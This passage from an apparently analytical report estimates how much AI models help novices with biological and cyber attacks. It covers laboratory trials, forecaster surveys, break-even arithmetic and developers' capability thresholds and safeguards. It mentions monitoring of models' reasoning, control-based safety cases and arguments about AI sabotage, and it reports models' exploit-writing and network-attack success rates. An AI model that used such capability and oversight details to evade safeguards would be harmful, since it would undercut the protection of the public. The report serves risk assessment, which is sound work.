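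Besides avoiding some of these mistakes, the models of 2026 cope much better with badly written questions, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Novices write many of these, so they may gain more from the improvement than a benchmark with carefully worded problems would suggest. However, better advice may not help more people succeed in a laboratory. As of early December 2026, no published laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested this year's models.

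Ageing also adds to the remaining variance, by an amount that grows with time. Suppose that new models change real uplift by an uncertain amount every six months, with a standard deviation of 4 points and each change independent of the last. The total error of the original trial would grow from 6.3 points to 8.5 after a year. A trial with ten times as many people would have an error of 7.6 points after the same year, so repeating the small trial, with an error of 6.3 points, would be better than relying on the old large one (own arithmetic with invented numbers). Models also tend to improve, so an old finding of low uplift is likely to be too low as well as less certain.

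Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Righetti writes in the lessons for METR that developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's participants were in the laboratory. The whole project cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to planned deployment. RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026, four months after the last participants finished. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 twelve days after publication and has released two further versions since.

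Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every release, but they become less informative as models improve. When a model scored below experts, that was reasonable evidence that it couldn't help much. Anthropic reported that, within a year, Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test. Mythos Preview later scored 57% on that test, compared with 22% for experts. A score that high can't rule out dangerous uplift, and the laboratory trial is a reason not to treat it as proof of uplift either.

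Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean for real people, and relying on benchmarks in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so one trial could cover several models at little extra cost. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a trial finds high uplift from a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable.

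Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when testing fails to keep up. They place the danger of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests detect danger at each level at some rate *r*. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If a system has passed a danger threshold and reached level *y*, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is:

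*P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from the threshold to y*

If the threshold is 5 and a system has reached level 10, a detection rate of 0.5 at every level leaves a chance of exp(−2.5), or 8%, of having missed the crossing. If evaluators don't build tests for more dangerous systems and the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to exp(−0.9), or 41%. With a rate of 2 up to level 6, it would be only 9%, even if the rate above that level stayed at 0.1 (own arithmetic, with rates that reproduce the results of Bova and colleagues). Thorough testing just past the threshold can therefore make up for thin testing at higher levels. It can't if the threshold lies well inside the thinly tested range, where Bova and colleagues found a chance of more than 80% of missing the crossing even with the better tests.

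The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms, but developers do allow this kind of gap. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no new automated test for Anthropic's higher biological and chemical threshold since 28 May 2026, a date before either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 was released.

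## How much forecasters changed their risk estimates after evaluation results

Estimating total risk from a test result requires a judgement about how attackers would behave, which no trial can supply. Researchers can ask well-informed people how much a hypothetical result would change their forecast of a catastrophe, or collect forecasts before and after a real result. The Forecasting Research Institute has done both for biology. It also helped GovAI run a small survey about cyber attacks.

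### Forecasts that assume a capability

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, supposing that tests had found that capability in early 2026. The table shows some of the experts' median estimates. The superforecasters' answers to the capability questions were similar.

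| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the third row, the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds (own arithmetic), slightly more than the 80% in the earlier safeguards example. But these safeguards include checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA, so an AI developer acting alone would probably remove less of the risk.

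Oddly, the median risk estimate rose more in response to a score on a written test than to half of non-experts being able to make a virus, even though making a virus is much closer to an actual attack. The experts may have reasoned that an AI system with that score would help trained people too. Or they may have given much the same answer to anything that sounded alarming, in which case the exact figures mean little.

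One of the thirteen capabilities already existed. After collecting the forecasts, the institute worked with SecureBio to test OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the best team of virologists. Most participants had not expected a model to do this until after 2030.

A forecaster's overall estimate should be the average of their estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone who estimates 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can think the capability is at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3% (own arithmetic). If the conditional forecasts were sincere and carefully considered, learning about o3 should have moved the median expert close to 1.5%.

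Forecasters' estimates apparently didn't change. Later that year, Parry and colleagues, also at the institute, asked 77 forecasters nearly the same question, and the median was again 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that people react less to a capability once it exists than they predict beforehand, perhaps because by then they can see how little else has changed.

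### Before and after the laboratory trial

In a survey by Parry and colleagues, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in Active Site's laboratory trial would complete the three core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

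The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the result, but the groups are too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and estimated the risk again. 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (own arithmetic), so the downward shift is probably not just noise in how people answer. At $1 trillion per outbreak, the 0.1-percentage-point fall in the median reduces expected damage by $1 billion a year, enough to change a decision about a safeguard whose cost and benefit are close.

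The shift is much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues found that among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but the middle half of their estimates before the results ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. People who agree about what novices can do in a laboratory can therefore disagree widely about the chance of an outbreak. This fits the earlier finding that ability accounts for only part of the uncertainty in total risk.

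### How strongly risk responds to measured success

Forecasters in the same survey also said what risk they would estimate if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of the people with AI succeeded again, 0.7% if 25% succeeded (compared with 5% of those with only the internet), and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

Economists describe this kind of relationship with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. For large changes, the usual version uses logarithms:

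*elasticity = ln(risk after / risk before) / ln(success rate after / success rate before)*

An elasticity of 1 means risk rises in proportion to success, and 0 means risk doesn't change with success. At 0.5, risk grows with the square root of success, so success has to quadruple for risk to double. The elasticity is ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(5), or 0.53, when success rises from 5% to 25%, and 0.64 when it rises from 5% to 50%. These elasticities and the ones below are our own calculations.

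Forecasters treated the trial as relevant to total risk but expected risk to grow much more slowly than novices' success. Both answers roughly fit a simple model in which about a third of the 0.3% comes from people like the trial's participants and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest stays the same. Five times the success would then raise total risk by a factor of about 2.3, and ten times the success by a factor of 4, compared with 2.3 and 4.3 in the survey. In this model, the elasticity rises with success because novices make up a growing share of the total.

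In Righetti's model, the elasticity is 0.45 when only graduates' laboratory success rises, from 1% to 11%, which roughly triples the chance of an epidemic. The elasticity is 0.79 in the full AI scenario, where PhDs also benefit and more people try. The forecasters' answers imply elasticities between these two values.

Transfer error could also make forecasters respond less to the results, since they may doubt that a trial of volunteers is good evidence about attackers. The survey suggests that this is the smaller part of the explanation, and that most of the weakening happens between the ability to make a virus and an actual outbreak. Most participants thought that success in the trial would correlate closely with the ability to make an influenza virus, and after seeing the real results they lowered their forecasts of that ability much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

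Accidents are one reason the estimated risk rose by a smaller factor than success did. The survey counts laboratory leaks as human-caused outbreaks, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about safety in professional laboratories. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and didn't change, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would rise from 0.15% to 0.55% when success rose fivefold, an elasticity of about 0.8 instead of 0.53. The survey didn't separate the two risks, so nobody knows the right correction. AI might also increase accidents by drawing more untrained people into laboratory work.

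The elasticities also depend on the starting estimate. Forecasters' median risk estimate was 0.2% after the real trial, but 0.3% for a hypothetical repeat with the same outcome. Both elasticities would be about 0.8 if measured from 0.2% instead of 0.3%. An elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6 is the best single estimate from the answers, but it depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point between rounded medians.

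If the forecasters' answers are roughly right, a government could use them to interpret the next trial. In his lessons for METR, Righetti uses an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. If the success rate were 5% without AI and 20% with it, the forecasters' answers would imply a yearly risk of about 0.6%, twice their estimate for a repeat of the original result (own arithmetic).

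### Imagined updates and real ones

The real trial allows a rough check on these hypothetical answers. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and about 5% did. At an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6, this result should have lowered the median risk estimate from 0.3% to about 0.12%. The estimate fell only to 0.2%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.25.

The smaller change may have been sensible. The trial tested models from mid-2025, but the forecasts were for 2028, and nine successes in total are weak evidence about the true success rates. Forecasters also expected later models to do somewhat better: after seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

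In a second comparison, which is harder to explain, forecasters expected 27% success with 2025 models before the trial and put the risk at 0.3%, but they put it at 0.7% if a 2026 trial had 25% success. The difference may arise because a group's medians don't have to be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be, or because a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would imply alarmingly fast progress. But asking people to imagine a much higher result also encourages them to give a higher number. Both comparisons are consistent with the o3 case, so conditional forecasts probably exaggerate how much real results change people's estimates.

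Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts of outbreak risk covered a much narrower range in the second survey. They take this as a sign that the trial and the exchange of forecasts built consensus. But forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, and people tend to move towards a group's view even when they have learned nothing new. Twelve of the original 77 forecasters also didn't return for the second survey, which could have narrowed the range if they held unusual views. To separate these effects, a survey would need some forecasters who saw only the trial results, some who saw only the other forecasts, and some who saw neither. The last group would also show how much estimates drift over three months without either.

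Even if the forecasters' consensus came entirely from the trial, each of them could still be as unsure as before about intent and severity.

### The survey on computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) applied the same approach to cyber attacks. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper covered worms that destroy or lock data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Respondents imagined a study in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working full-time for three months, to write the most difficult part of such a worm. They also assumed that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

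The main survey, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts. The table gives their median answers for 2026. The baseline probabilities are this report's own calculations from the reported ratios.

| | Baseline | With the AI capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10bn of damage: experts | 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same: superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3 |
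| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15bn | $67bn | 4.5 |
| The same: superforecasters | $10bn | $33bn | 3.3 |

The ratios agree fairly well, but the dollar amounts don't. Halstead and Righetti estimate from past attacks that such worms have cost about $1 billion a year, and they find the respondents' baselines of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. They also combined the respondents' estimates of attackers' capability and willingness with their own damage figures in a risk model. In that model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year, counting only the first major attack. The experts' direct answers in the table imply that AI adds $52 billion a year, and the superforecasters' answers imply $23 billion.

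A safeguard's benefit depends on the dollars of harm it prevents, so agreement on the ratio isn't enough to decide whether it is worth its cost. A safeguard that cost $20 billion and removed 80% of the added damage would be worth it according to the median expert's direct answers, but not according to the risk model (own arithmetic). Forecasters seem better at judging how much a capability would multiply a risk than at judging the size of the original risk.

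The median respondent thought that keeping the model closed and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders access four months before everyone else, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, a more cautious view than the biology experts took of their package of measures.

Halstead and Righetti call their expert survey a pilot. They recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to revise their answers after a discussion. The median expert expected the capability described in the report to arrive in the early 2030s. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which wrote working attacks for a set of known browser flaws 181 times. An earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti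 do not think the public had access to the capability when they wrote the report, but they find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would provide it.

Across the three surveys, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would improve at tasks they do by themselves, and overestimated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. A forecaster who expects a high benchmark score to mean a large gain for attackers will overestimate the risk when asked to imagine that score. This is a reason to trust risk estimates that assume a trial result more than those that assume a benchmark score.

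### Scoring a question by how much it would inform

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier developed a way to measure how much the answer to a question should change a forecast, before the answer is known. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 questions about such events, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of extinction risk would be if it happened.

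The score they used is the expected fall in uncertainty about the final outcome. For an event with probability *q*, it is:

*score = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)*

Here *p* is the current probability of the outcome, *p₁* is its probability if the event happens and *p₀* is its probability if it doesn't. *H(x)* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*). It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%. Dividing the score by *H(p)* gives the share of the uncertainty that learning whether the event happens would remove on average. An event scores low if it is very unlikely or if it would barely change the probability of the outcome.

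The best question removed 6.3% of the uncertainty. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Only eight people scored the questions, so the exact factor is unreliable.

The repeat of the laboratory trial can be scored the same way. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding 25% success with AI, which would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, and that the risk is otherwise 0.3%. The trial would then remove about 0.7% of the uncertainty about an outbreak (own arithmetic, with an invented 10%). The score is small, but almost any early evidence about a rare event scores low, because even a forecaster who knew the true yearly risk would not know whether the outbreak would happen.

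Scores like this share the weakness of stated conditional forecasts. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by measuring how far prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, moved when the answer to a related question became known. Eight language models proposed such questions for 293 markets. Even the best models' questions scored only slightly higher than randomly chosen moments, because prices move all the time for other reasons. This is another reason for including a comparison group in surveys like the one around the laboratory trial.

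The score measures what information is worth to someone rewarded according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The expected fall in variance likewise measures what information is worth to someone penalised by squared error. A government choosing safeguards has different stakes, so the score is not the same as the information's value for its decision.

Suppose an outbreak costs $1 trillion and a safeguard would prevent half of all outbreaks. With the numbers above, the average risk is 0.34%, so the safeguard prevents $1.7 billion of expected damage a year. If it costs $2.5 billion a year, the government should buy it only if the trial finds 25% success. The safeguard would then prevent $3.5 billion of expected damage, for a gain of $1 billion. The trial has a 10% chance of finding this, so it is worth $100 million a year. If the safeguard costs $1 billion,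 it is worth buying whatever the trial finds, and at $5 billion it is never worth buying. In both cases the trial is worth nothing to the decision, although its informativeness score is the same at all three prices (own arithmetic).

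## Whether a finding of low uplift makes intent and severity irrelevant

The sceptic's argument that multiplying by an uncertain number gives an uncertain product fails when the other number is zero. If an AI system gives attackers no help, it adds no harm, however many people want to attack and however deadly an attack would be. A developer who could show that uplift is zero could release the system without studying intent or severity.

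### What a low result does that a high one can't

Write the harm that AI adds in a year as

*AI-added harm = u × K*

where *u* is uplift in percentage points and *K* is the yearly harm per point, which covers intent, severity and everything else a capability evaluation leaves out. Suppose a study measures *u* exactly, and the 90% interval for *K* runs from *K_low* to *K_high*. For any *u* above zero, the interval for AI-added harm has

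*ratio = K_high / K_low*

*width = u × (K_high − K_low)*

The top of the harm estimate is the same multiple of the bottom at any level of uplift, but the gap between them shrinks in proportion to uplift. In the safeguards example, each point of uplift adds between $0.1 billion and $48.25 billion of harm a year, so the top is about 480 times the bottom. At 10 points of uplift, AI adds between $1 billion and $482 billion a year. At a thousandth of a point, it adds between $100,000 and $48 million (own arithmetic). That whole range is far below the $2 billion price of the safeguards, so the decision whether to buy them doesn't depend on where in the range the true figure lies. At 10 points, the range includes figures both below and above $2 billion, so the decision still depends on intent and severity.

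A finding of low uplift can make intent and severity irrelevant only to estimates of the risk that AI adds. Even a finding of zero uplift would not narrow Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths without AI.

Uplift also has to be near zero for everybody who might attack, because the added harm is a sum over groups:

*AI-added harm = u₁K₁ + u₂K₂ + u₃K₃ + …*

If AI doubled the laboratory success of people with PhDs but didn't help anyone else, the yearly chance of an epidemic under Righetti's central values would be about 0.28% instead of 0.16% (own arithmetic). A trial of novices would miss that increase. A tester can show that a system is dangerous by finding one group it helps, but has to rule out help to every group to show that it is safe.

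AI can also add harm without providing uplift in the sense of a higher success rate. Anterola and colleagues separate three changes in their cyber model: more attacks, a higher chance that each succeeds, and more damage per success. An AI system that wrote phishing messages no better than a criminal's, but a hundred times as many, would provide zero uplift per attempt and could still do a lot of damage.

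### Arguing from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make, the simplest of which is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The others rely on control measures, the system's trustworthiness, or the advice of other AI systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument for cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways a model could add to the risk, derives test tasks from them, and argues that a model that fails the tests couldn't do the corresponding real-world tasks.

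Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a similar argument about sabotage by AI systems themselves. As long as that risk is only just plausible, the case against it can "rely heavily on capability limitations".

These arguments are easiest to support when nobody succeeds even with AI. Uplift is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, so it can't be larger than the success rate with AI, and researchers can set an upper limit on it without a comparison group. If none of *n* people succeed, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Seeing no successes among 1,200 people with AI would therefore rule out an uplift above about 0.25 percentage points for people like them (own arithmetic).

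Automated tests of a model working alone need no volunteers, but testers often run few attempts. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the whole attack in none of 10 attempts, and they list its success rate as below 5%. Ten failures can't establish a rate that low, since the 95% upper limit is about 26%, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time (own arithmetic). Models also get further when testers let them use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A finding that a model can't complete an attack therefore applies only to the token budget tested, and a well-funded attacker may have a bigger one than the tester.

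### How low is low enough

Real studies never show that uplift is exactly zero, only that it is probably below some figure. Whether that figure is low enough depends on the break-even uplift. If safeguards cost *C* a year and remove a share *f* of the harm AI adds, it is

*u\* = C / (f × K)*

In the safeguards example, this is $2 billion / (0.8 × $10 billion), or 0.25 points.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the upper limit of the 95% interval for uplift on the core tasks is 6.9 points. The simpler formula below gives an upper limit of about 6 points. Both are at least 24 times the break-even figure. If uplift were 6.9 points, the safeguards would prevent $55 billion of harm a year for $2 billion.

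A much larger trial could in principle get down to 0.25 points. Suppose a share *p* of people succeed in both groups, each with *n* people. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the top of the 95% interval is 1.96 times that. Setting the top equal to the break-even uplift and solving for *n* gives

*n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 / u\*)²*

With *p* at 6%, about the rate in Active Site's trial, and *u\** at 0.25 points, this is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 × (1.96 / 0.0025)², or about 70,000 people in each group (own arithmetic, like the other sample sizes here). Even at that size, the trial would rule out an uplift of 0.25 points only about half the time if AI truly made no difference, because chance would put the AI group slightly ahead in half of all trials. A 90% chance of ruling it out would take about 190,000 people per group. At Active Site's average cost per participant,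 the smaller of these trials would cost $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the safeguards cost for a year. The real cost would be lower, since most of Active Site's costs were fixed, but there would be many other obstacles to putting 140,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work.

The required study size rises steeply with the harm caused by each point of uplift. If each point causes ten times as much harm, the break-even uplift is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many people.

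| Harm per point | Break-even uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | 25 points | The existing trial is enough |
| $1bn | 2.5 points | About 700 |
| $10bn | 0.25 points | About 70,000 |
| $48.25bn | 0.05 points | About 1.6 million |

An uplift of 1 point would be negligible in the first two rows and far too high in the last two. Nobody can tell whether an uplift is negligible or too high without estimating intent and severity, so a finding of low uplift does not make them irrelevant.

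A 95% confidence limit is a stricter standard than the safeguards example requires, because the government in that example drops the safeguards once *expected* uplift falls below 0.25 points. Suppose the two groups in a trial succeed equally often. An analyst who began with no view about the size of uplift, but was sure that AI doesn't make people worse at the task, would need about 11,500 people per group to reach that threshold. With the example's prior, in which uplift is 0, 1 or 10 points, about 1,300 per group would be enough, but only because that prior rules out values between 0 and 1.

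Transfer error is a bigger problem than any of this. The earlier illustration assumed that the gap between volunteers and real attackers has a standard deviation of 5 points. That is 20 times the break-even uplift, and testing more volunteers would not reduce it.

So an uplift trial can hardly ever justify leaving out cheap safeguards against a terrible outcome, but it can more easily justify leaving out expensive ones. For the drastic measure that costs $100 billion a year and removes the same 80% of harm, the break-even uplift is 12.5 points, well above the trial's limit. It is still about two standard deviations above the trial's result after adding the assumed transfer error (own arithmetic). A government could reasonably cite the trial as a reason not to take such a measure against mid-2025 models.

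### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers have mostly adopted the approach this arithmetic supports, adding protections when they can't show that a model is safe without them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. They include defences against theft of the model and classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. The company's rules at the time required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

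Anthropic also wanted practice in running the protections before they became essential. The protections moderately increased computing costs and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake, but these drawbacks were small compared with the harm at stake.

OpenAI made the same kind of choice for GPT-5, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. It did so again in August 2026 with Astra, a forthcoming and much more powerful model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests, it "cannot rule out" its highest level of cyber capability for Astra. While testing continued, OpenAI restricted the model's network access, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal projects that did not meet the new security requirements.

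These decisions depend on how each developer words its thresholds. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries are based on quotations by Anterola and colleagues.

| Developer | Lower biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | None |
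| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

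Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to expected harm, so applying them requires some view of intent and severity. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's are closer to OpenAI's. That makes them easier to test, but whoever set them still needed to judge intent and severity when deciding how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

Whether uplift counts as low also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's lower biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, whereas CSIS recommends using the tools that an attacker already has, which now include other AI models. Suppose three models are released in turn and each adds 0.2 points to the one before. Each is below the break-even figure of 0.25 when compared with its predecessor, but compared with the tools of 2021, the second adds 0.4 points and the third adds 0.6 (own arithmetic). A developer asking what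 its own release changes has a fair reason to use today's tools. A government making rules for the whole industry should use a fixed date, because otherwise it could approve every step of a large increase.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher biological threshold. Anthropic's covers models that could replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's covers models that could help experts create dangerous new biological threats, or that could create a threat from start to finish without people. Google DeepMind's framework has no published equivalent.

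Developers can reword a threshold as well as test against it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" met the literal wording of its higher threshold, which then referred to significantly helping groups such as teams backed by experts. It argued that this wording did not match the risk it was worried about, and the next month it changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). The new version is more specific about the danger and harder for a model to reach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework, after Astra came close to the Critical level. There are good reasons to correct bad wording, but a company that sets the threshold, runs the tests and pays for the safeguards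 may also be tempted to reword the threshold to avoid paying for them. Outsiders can't easily tell from a test result which reason lay behind a change.

### When another test is worth running

Once a developer has turned on safeguards without waiting for proof that its model has crossed a capability threshold, another test of that threshold can change the developer's decision only if the result justifies turning them off or shows that stronger ones are needed.

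Suppose the government in the safeguards example can also buy an upgrade. The basic safeguards still cost $2 billion a year and remove 80% of the harm. The upgrade costs another $5 billion and raises the share to 95%. At the expected uplift of 2.3 points, the upgrade would prevent an extra $3.45 billion of harm, less than its cost, so the government begins with the basic version. The table shows what a perfect measurement of uplift would then be worth (own arithmetic).

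| What the government is willing to do after the test | Value of the test per year |
|---|---|
| Drop the safeguards or upgrade them | $3bn |
| Upgrade them only | $2bn |
| Drop them only | $1bn |
| Neither | 0 |

In 2025, Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Its current policy is to keep protections at least as strong as those for models at that threshold, and to improve them over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that this commitment holds whatever competitors do. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 and several later models as past the threshold only as a precaution, and found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed it. As long as the company keeps the protections whatever the result, another test of the same threshold would do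 little to change its decisions about them. The test might still be useful for calibrating benchmarks, or for a government deciding whether to require the same protections of all developers.

Tests of higher thresholds are different, as Astra shows. On 1 September 2026, less than a month after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already described plans to secure the company's research environments and extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A company would not want to pay that for every model, so a test that shows which ones need the monitoring is valuable.

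OpenAI has placed Astra at the Critical level, so it can no longer argue that the model is unable to help with serious cyber attacks. Any case for releasing it has to rest on the safeguards.

### Making thresholds comparable

A finding that a model is below the threshold means little to outsiders if every company has a different threshold and tests for it privately. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and introduced safeguards and a programme of vetted access. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models voluntarily.

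Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which companies could exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. For cyber, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack within 100 million tokens. Further levels would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems. To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success always meets that requirement, and with one success in ten the lower end is about 0.25% (own arithmetic). The rule is still sensible, since completing the attack once shows that the model can do it. The remaining weakness is that people would take ten failures as reassurance.

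They found no equivalent for biology. All three companies' lower thresholds describe similar dangers, but no existing test covers a whole attack, leaves room for models to score higher, and has been checked by several organisations. They sketch a possible minimum that would apply when the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift ratio passed a set level, such as 2. The ratio would count only help with the stages that now hold attackers back.

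The Active Site trial covers only part of an attack, but it shows that whether such a rule applies could depend on the outcome chosen. Its pooled estimates put the 90th percentile of the uplift ratio at about 1.9 for the core sequence and 2.1 for a typical laboratory task (own arithmetic, assuming log-normal curves). A ratio is also a poor guide to whether uplift is negligible. Doubling the internet group's 6.6% success rate would add 6.6 percentage points, 26 times the break-even figure in the safeguards example, while doubling a rate of 0.1% would add only 0.1 points.

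A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous capability can try to show that its safeguards keep the capability away from attackers. The uplift that matters is then what attackers get despite the safeguards, and it too has to be close to zero. For the leading models in cyber, Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access adds $68 billion of harm a year. They calculate that bringing this below $1 billion would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. The comparison is loose, because the $1 billion comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and have no evidence that any existing system of vetted access meets it.

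## When easier attacks attract more attackers

The calculation of how far a perfect measurement would narrow the risk estimate assumed that uplift and intent are independent, which is hard to believe because it means people are no more inclined to attempt an attack when AI makes it easier. As Righetti points out, someone who expects a year of work on a virus and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. Skill and intent may also go together because people trained in laboratory biology are more aware that making a virus is an option.

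Difficulty is only one of the things that deter attackers. Many terrorists want attention or political concessions, and simpler methods serve those aims better. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill people on their own side. A virus would still be the wrong weapon for them even if it were easier to make. It might appeal more to someone acting alone, who has fewer allies to protect.

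### Raising ability and intent together

Righetti varied laboratory success and the rate of attempts for graduates only, leaving everyone else at the baseline.

| Graduates' laboratory success | Yearly attempts per million able graduates | Expected deaths a year, all groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | About 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | Under 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 | Under 33,000 |
| 10% | 1 | Over 100,000 |

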